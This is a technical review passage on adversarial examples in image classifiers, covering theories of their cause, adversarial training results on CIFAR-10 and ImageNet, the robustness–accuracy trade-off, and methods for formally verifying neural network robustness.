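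Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, raises a related question from the philosophy of science about whether non-robust features are real properties of cats and dogs that people fail to notice, or by-products of how neural networks process images. A pattern can help prediction and still be an artefact of the instrument, like lens flare in a photograph.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented it internally in nearly the same way as the training image. They expected the altered image to keep only the training image's features that this network used. A new network trained on the altered images in the ordinary way was considerably more robust than usual.

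In Crawford and colleagues' replication, this network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on ordinary data. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network's was 61.6%. About 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored above 0.10, so non-robust features were present again even though they had supposedly been removed from the data. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the data. That supports Buckner's doubt more than it supports the phrase "features of the data".

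### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition, a way networks can represent features internally, could cause adversarial examples. A layer with m units outputs m numbers, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a network that represents more than m features in the layer must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition.

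If feature i is active with strength aᵢ along the direction vᵢ, then measuring feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), where the sum runs over all other features i.

When features overlap, activity in one changes the readings of others, and the sum of these effects on a feature's reading is called interference. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many together. Suppose that feature j overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and that the adversary can change every feature by up to 0.05. Changing j directly moves its reading by up to 0.05, while changing the other 50 can move it by a further 0.25. The resulting perturbation would look like noise, because the 50 features may be unrelated apart from sharing the same space.

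Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions by letting them overlap. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature is active. If features are rarely active together, overlap causes little error, and the network stores more of them. Across 30 networks, worst-case reconstruction error generally rose with superposition. They also trained the toy networks adversarially, which reduced superposition even when the data stayed the same.

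As an exception to the trend, vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs, and networks with equal amounts of superposition could differ in robustness. Robustness therefore depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

The evidence is weaker for real networks. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different degrees of adversarial training. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that reconstruction accuracy is a proxy, and that they could not change superposition in a real network to test its effect on robustness.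 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that a formula for attacks based on overlapping features does not by itself show that superposition is the source of those attacks.

### Predicting the attack from the geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted what the attacks would look like. In their toy task, each input value is evidence for one of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network first compresses the input into m dimensions with a matrix W and then computes a score for each class from a direction w. To move the answer from class A to class B, the best change under ℓ2 is proportional to

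Wᵀ(w_B − w_A).

This changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with the difference between A and B, including classes unrelated to either. PGD's changes matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When m equalled k, the network had room to give every class its own direction, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The researchers could recompute the correct class after each change, so they excluded attacks that had really altered it.

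Attacks may also transfer between networks because the networks arrange their class directions in similar ways. In the same experiments, when the input values were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged these directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were changed so that evidence for certain classes tended to occur together, the networks had less freedom in arranging the directions. With the strongest correlations, they settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

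Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack would affect the eight classes it was not aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Superposition in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network whose last layer has enough dimensions for its classes, though earlier layers may have superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

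### How the two accounts could fit together

Non-robust features and superposition can both help explain brittleness, because the first concerns what a network learns and the second concerns how the network stores it. A network that uses thousands of weak patterns has more features to store, so their representations must overlap more. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on these patterns. If the network drops them, it has fewer features to store, and superposition decreases.

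*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) tested this chain with Gorton and Lewis's toy network. Elimadi designated 30 of the 100 features as robust and multiplied their values by 6.0. He designated the other 70 as non-robust and multiplied their values by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

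The set-up partly guarantees the exact match, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. In this experiment, "non-robust" means weak. The adversary's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The adversary could therefore change the input by several times the size of any weak feature, and a network that ignored all the weak features lost little reconstruction accuracy. The toy task also has no labels, so these features are not useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The result shows that the proposed chain can work, but not that it operates in image classifiers.

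The two accounts disagree about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern is fragile because a small change to the image reverses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine that network's answer.

### Robustness can need more examples

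Neither account covers how much data robustness would take or how large a network it would need. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes that each form a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. They proved that learning a classifier robust to ℓ∞ perturbations can take on the order of √d times as many examples as learning an accurate one. For d = 3,072, that factor is about 55, ignoring constants.

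A linear classifier must estimate the weight of each coordinate from examples, and with few examples most of the weights are badly wrong. These errors largely cancel on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can choose inputs that make them add up. This result is a theorem about one simple kind of data, and it does not give the number of photographs a robust image classifier would need.

### Concentration in high dimensions

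A different argument uses the geometry of high-dimensional space and applies to any classifier, however it was trained. On many high-dimensional distributions, a function that changes slowly is almost constant. Its Lipschitz constant L is the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. A distribution satisfies *isoperimetry*, in the form that Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, use, if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

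P[ |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp( −d t² / (2cL²) )

for some fixed number c. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of such inputs wrong, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest error. This distance cannot change by more than x moves, so L = 1. It is zero on the 1% of inputs that are errors, but if its average were large, the inequality would require it to be zero on fewer than 1%. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and inputs of typical length 1, the average distance is at most about 0.06. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises this limit only to about 0.10. Almost every input is therefore close to an error, even for an extremely accurate classifier.

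The argument's weak point is its assumption about the data, because photographs do not fill their 3,072 dimensions as a Gaussian cloud does. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate that ImageNet has an effective dimension of about 40. With d = 40 and a 1% error rate, the limit on the distance to the nearest error is about half the length of a typical input, and a change that large would be easy to notice. Concentration also does not explain why one network's nearest error would fool another network.

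### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke used isoperimetry to prove a limit that involves the size of the network. Take n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Merely fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

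CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of dimension d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million, and a Lipschitz constant near one needs roughly 150 million parameters. With one million parameters the lower bound on the constant is about 12, and with 50,000 it is about 55. If inputs have a typical length of 1, a constant of 12 would allow the output to change from −1 to +1 over a distance of about 0.17.

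The proof bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels of +1 and −1. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, concentration makes it nearly constant, so it fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law.

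The theorem's main assumptions are that the labels contain noise, the model fits them below the noise level, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do, the parameters are not astronomically large, and the output varies smoothly with the parameters. The theorem does not apply when training stops before the model fits the noise, as it did for Nakkiran's black and white images.

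The law also gives only a lower bound on steepness. A network with 150 million parameters can still be very steep, and the theorem provides no way to train a smooth one. It measures steepness in the ℓ2 norm and fit by squared error on the training examples, and a low Lipschitz constant in that setting does not guarantee high robust accuracy on new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to connect the law to robust test error, a problem Bubeck and Sellke left open.

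Whether 150 million is a realistic figure depends on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, the standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and called the comparison highly speculative. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they predicted that a robust network needs about 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robustly trained network had at the time.

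Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the assumption about the inputs and proved a lower bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d, for any distribution on a bounded space. By this bound, about 50,000 parameters might be enough for CIFAR-10, 3,072 times fewer than with the factor d. The two results are consistent, since a weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee, but they leave a huge range for the number of parameters needed for real photographs. Wu and colleagues note that networks with about a million parameters, between the two figures, can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

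They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) for models of any size, where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension. For CIFAR-10 this is about 1.004, which is too small to matter in practice. The bound matters only when n is exponentially large in d.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations differ on why attacks transfer between networks. If useful patterns in the data were enough to cause transfer, attacks should transfer between any two networks that had learned the same task from the same kind of data. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task with independent inputs, the networks learned the task with over 95% accuracy, yet attacks rarely transferred between them. Transfer in that task depended on how the networks arranged their features. The two explanations are harder to separate for photographs, because correlations in the data influence both which patterns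 a network learns and how it arranges them.

The explanations also imply different remedies. If superposition is the main cause, giving a network enough dimensions should make it robust without any change to the data. If non-robust features are the main cause, a network with more dimensions should stay brittle unless the data or training objective changes. Ilyas and colleagues' filtered images are evidence for the second explanation, since changing only the data made a network much more robust to small changes to its inputs. There is still no method for running the matching experiment, which would reduce superposition in a full-sized image network without changing anything else.

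If some errors come from steepness that has nothing to do with useful features, smoother training should remove only those errors. Crawford and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, the share of successful attacks that were bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter useful features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. At 8/255, the smoother network's robust accuracy was 0.6%, no better than the ordinary network's.

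## Training on adversarial inputs: what it gains and what it costs

Unlike smoother training, adversarial training raises robust accuracy at 8/255 well above zero. The network learns from attacked versions of its own training images, and the attacks change as the network learns. Mądry and colleagues' goal was to find the weights θ that minimise the robust risk:

min E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

### The training loop

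A typical loop for CIFAR-10 looks like this, with settings from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Add random noise to each image within the budget of 8/255, then run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current weights.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, keep their original labels, and compute how the loss on them changes with each weight.
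4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.
5. Discard the altered images and continue with the next batch.

The altered images are of little further use because they were built to fool the old weights. Step 3 treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the δ that maximizes it. PGD finds that δ only approximately, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

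Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to generating the attacks. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) count one forward pass (computing the scores) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) for each attack step, and assume a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward one. If a forward pass is one unit, an ordinary training iteration takes three units and ten attack steps add 30, so the iteration takes eleven times as much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues put the multiple at nine, probably because an attack needs the gradient only for the image and can skip the one for the weights.

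### Balancing two goals with TRADES

The loop above trains only on attacked images, so nothing in it directly rewards accuracy on clean ones. In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced a loss called TRADES, which separates the two goals:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL( p(x), p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the network's list of probabilities for the image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the answer was right. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

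Suppose one network gives a clean cat picture a 90% probability of "cat" and the attacked version 60%, with "dog" as the only other label. A second network gives 70% and 65%. The first terms are 0.105 and 0.357, and the divergences are 0.226 and 0.006. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.36, so the first network scores slightly better. With β = 5, they are 1.24 and 0.38, so the second network, which is less confident but steadier, scores far better.

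Raising β, the weight on stability, usually lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, but the best value depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%, so raising β above 3 made both worse.

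### From 44% to about 74%

RobustBench tracks progress on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The table lists the main advances and gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced for each network.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES (budget 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
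| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs from outside CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network, also with outside photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images instead of outside photographs | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A modified network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

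The first two networks have the same design, so TRADES appears to have added nine points, though some of that gain may come from other details of training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reached 53.42% by stopping plain adversarial training early, although its network was twice as wide.

Most of the later gains came from additional training data. The 2020 network trained with outside photographs had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, while the same design without them reached 57.14%. Synthetic images later improved robustness too. Most come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in a transformer's training data. Trained on only the 50,000 real photographs, the transformer had a clean accuracy of 77.16% and a robust accuracy of 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic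 images for every real one, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The results fit Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that learning to be robust can require many more examples than learning to be accurate.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives a higher figure, 75.28%, as the record. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), in which Amini and colleagues took the trained 73.71% network and added an operator before each activation function that replaces values close to their average with the average itself. This masks the gradient much as rounding does, and the same kind of adaptive attack reduced the figure to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. A second CIFAR-10 network also did worse with the operator, at 68.94% compared with 71.07% without it. As of April 2026, RobustBench ranked the unmodified 73.71% network first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June.

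Wu, Song and colleagues probably have the highest AutoAttack result that no stronger attack has lowered, at 74.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. They trained their largest transformer for 10,000 epochs, five times as long as the network it displaced. RobustBench did not list it in April 2026, so it has had less scrutiny than the 73.71% network. More recent work has improved the training method without raising the record. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal and reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy.

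Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous best (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). Their transformer has a billion weights and was trained on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training with a one-step attack on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, then finished with a short phase using a three-step attack on full-size images. In a smaller test, shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

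### How far more computing power could go

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best robust accuracy grew roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much computation would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%. But they used at most one million synthetic images, so a shortage of data may explain part of the slow growth.

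Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data too. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a standard family of image networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of very different quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula,

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while E remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The formula correctly predicted the losses for two generator settings that they had left out of the fit.

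By this formula, the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues used a similar amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They trained their 73.71% network with a similar approach and more computation.

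The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors and hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the 73.71% network. These exact numbers are not very reliable because they extrapolate far beyond the data. Any formula with a constant E must level off somewhere, and the experiments covered only WideResNets on CIFAR-10. The finding that more computation alone improves robust accuracy very little with current methods is more reliable, because both studies reached it.

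### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if the attack had changed the true class of some images. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three people labelled the attacked images and later the originals. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images as input, also labelled the attacked ones.

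The three people were right on an average of about 64% of the attacked images that fooled the network. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. A stricter count gave 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. An image was invalid unless at least two of the four raters named its original class or one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

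The evidence is thin because all three raters belonged to the research team. Some of the photographs were also hard to label even unaltered. The reported averages imply that the raters mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions.

Even so, a network that labelled the benchmark's images exactly as people do would score only about 90%, and the rest would wrongly count as errors. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. They propose removing such images from the benchmark, but a fixed list would not work for long, because AutoAttack builds new images for every network. Earlier experiments that they cite also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve.

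The benchmark can also reward the opposite fault, ignoring a change that matters. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, a network that still labels it "horse" gets full credit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues criticised norm-based robustness for this reason in 2020. Adversarial training may teach the same fault, because it gives every altered image its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images.

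### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first from an ordinary network of the same design and then from the best ordinary model on record. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

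| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Same design (models compared) | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.92 (41) | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −4.04 (9) | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −13.96 (10) | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 (30) | −17.88 |

An ordinary network of the same design typically misclassifies about 4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so losing 7.92 points of clean accuracy to ℓ∞ adversarial training roughly triples the number of errors. Comparison with the best model exaggerates the loss from adversarial training, because that model may have a better design or far more training data. Comparison with a network of the same design probably understates the loss for some adversarially trained networks, because they were also trained on millions of synthetic images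 that their ordinary counterparts were not.

These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. More and better data have raised both clean and robust accuracy. The trade-off between them appears when the data and the network stay the same, as when someone raises β in TRADES.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

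In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a case in which no training method can avoid a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It resembles the earlier example of 3,072 weak clues, whose averages differ by 0.1 between cats and dogs, but adds one strong clue, which is +1 or −1 and points to the right class 95% of the time. An adversary who can move every value by 0.1 barely affects the strong clue but can give a cat's weak clues exactly the distribution of a dog's.

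A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better on ordinary inputs, it must follow the weak clues when they contradict the strong one, because in those cases the weak clues are nearly always right. Such contradictions make up about 5% of ordinary inputs but about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong clue is right instead. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases because the inputs look the same.

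Suppose the model has a clean accuracy of 99%. Following the strong clue in an ordinary contradiction is always an error. Errors can make up at most 1% of inputs, and contradictions make up 5%, so the model can follow the strong clue in at most a fifth of contradictions. Under attack, it is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs where the strong clue is right, or 19% of all inputs. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p, a clean error rate of e limits robust accuracy to at most e · p/(1 − p). More data cannot raise this limit because it follows from the distribution alone.

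Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) replied in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the conflict comes from how researchers define robustness. The usual definition requires a classifier to give every x + δ the label of x, whereas theirs requires it to give x + δ the label that the data distribution assigns to x + δ itself. In the constructed case, an attacked cat usually looks just like a dog with a misleading strong clue, and nearly all ordinary inputs that look like this are dogs. Under their definition, "dog" is therefore the right answer, and the most accurate classifier is also the most robust.

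Which definition is better depends on whether the alteration changed what the image shows. If people still see a cat in an altered photograph of a cat, "dog" is a mistake regardless of the statistics. For attacked images that really do now show another class, the usual definition counts the wrong answer as correct. The new definition is also hard to apply, because nobody knows the true distribution of labels for altered photographs and training has to approximate it. On RobustBench, Pang and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 89.01% and a robust accuracy of 63.35%. Another network of the same design, trained by the usual definition with the same number of synthetic images, has 88.54% and 64.20%. In this comparison, the new definition gave slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower robust accuracy.

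The theorem covers a constructed case, which photographs may not resemble. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters recognised most of the attacked pictures that fooled the best network, so those pictures still contained usable clues. This is only suggestive evidence that photographs differ from the constructed case, because the attacks targeted the network and not the people.

### Robust networks and human judgement

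Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only near its training images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust networks on images farther away. They built 1,008 images that four robust ImageNet networks, with accuracies under AutoAttack from 42.2% to 62.3%, classify differently from one another.

For each image, they chose two of the networks and two classes, such as lion and race car. They then searched an image generator's inputs for one that produced a picture that one network confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. The generator kept the results looking like objects instead of noise. Sixty people chose between the two classes, and ten of them judged each image.

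On images built to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches any given answer, but one network could have scored far above the others. In a simulation where people's answers followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. People largely agreed with each other, and the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. Yet even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

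Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to build the images, so the construction did not push their average agreement with people towards 50%. These networks agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were not significantly closer to human judgement, although a test on so few networks could easily have missed a moderate relationship. These disagreements do not contradict the networks' robust accuracy figures, because the search was not restricted to images within 4/255 of a real photograph.

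## Proving robustness by computing bounds

The robust accuracies in the previous section all come from searches that may have missed an adversarial example. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that there is none to find. It works on one image x₀ at a time, with true label y. If f_i(x) is the network's score for label i, the margin at an altered image x is

h(x) = f_y(x) − max f_i(x), where the maximum runs over the wrong labels i.

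The network classifies x correctly when the margin h(x) is positive, so a verifier must determine whether h(x) > 0 for every x in the perturbation set around x₀. It can prove this by finding any positive lower bound on the margin over that set, without computing the smallest margin itself.

A verifier is *sound* if it never labels an image safe when a counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which only lowers certified accuracy, but if a verifier is unsound, its certified accuracy is no longer a guarantee.

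### Why exact verification is hard

Most work on verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. If every neuron stayed in one state over the whole perturbation set, the network would be linear on that set, and linear programming, a standard method, would find the worst change quickly. In general, different inputs put the neurons in different states, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

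*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can be on or off in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. One property it proved is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. This property covers a whole region of situations, so verification is not limited to small changes around one input.

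They also argued that the general problem of deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed violating input quickly by running the network on it. But finding one is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and there is no known algorithm that is fast on all such problems. The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The encoding works as follows:

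1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. Each clause becomes a neuron. For "a or b or not c", the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + 1 − c)). This is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU stops a clause with three true parts from counting three times.
3. The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses, it reaches n only if all of them hold.

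A fast method for deciding whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The encoding is flawed because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Setting a to 0.5 would satisfy both "a or a or a" and "not a or not a or not a", which contradict each other. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values by requiring ReLU(e − a) + ReLU(a − 1 + e) to lie between 0 and e, for some small e. But at a = 0.5 this expression is 0, so the requirement does not exclude it. Requiring ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) to equal 0 does work, because that expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in the original proof and shows that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer.

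The same construction is useful for testing verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which encodes 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not, and the right answers are known in advance. A second output is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1, and the benchmark rejects such inputs.

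NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so a particular trained network may be much easier to verify, especially if a quick calculation can show that most of its neurons never change state.

### Interval bounds

The simplest such calculation gives each neuron a lowest and a highest possible value, starting from the input and working forward one layer at a time. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

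y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is the absolute value of x, and x lies between −1 and 1, so y is never more than 1. Since −x lies in the same range, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and adding the two ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. The upper bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent and allows both to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

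Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. The bound of 2 is too loose, but splitting the input range at zero gives a tighter one. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron always outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same holds for x between −1 and 0, with the neurons swapped. The two halves cover every input, so y is at most 1 everywhere, which proves the property.

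### Linear bounds

A linear relaxation bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then its output is never above the line that joins the two ends of its graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The output is also never below 0 or below z. These three lines form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. For the absolute-value network, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum, without a split.

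*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains how CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, applies such bounds to a deep network. CROWN starts from the margin, which is a linear function of the last layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each positively weighted neuron with a line below the neuron's graph, and each negatively weighted neuron with a line above it. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN repeats the replacement until it has a linear function of the input, whose minimum is as easy to find as the worst change for the cat-and-dog classifier.

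The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first has to bound every neuron in the earlier layers in the same way, and a practical network may have millions of neurons. The lower line can be any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, because such a line never rises above the ReLU. A later version called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

Linear bounds are not always exact. Suppose two more neurons subtract ReLU(2x) and ReLU(−2x) from the absolute-value network. The output is then |x| − 2|x| = −|x|, which is never above 0. But at x = 0, the triangles allow the first two neurons to output 0.5 each while the new ones output 0, so the best upper bound they give is 1. Splitting at zero fixes this too, because every neuron is either always active or always inactive on each half, which makes the calculation exact.

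### Branch-and-bound

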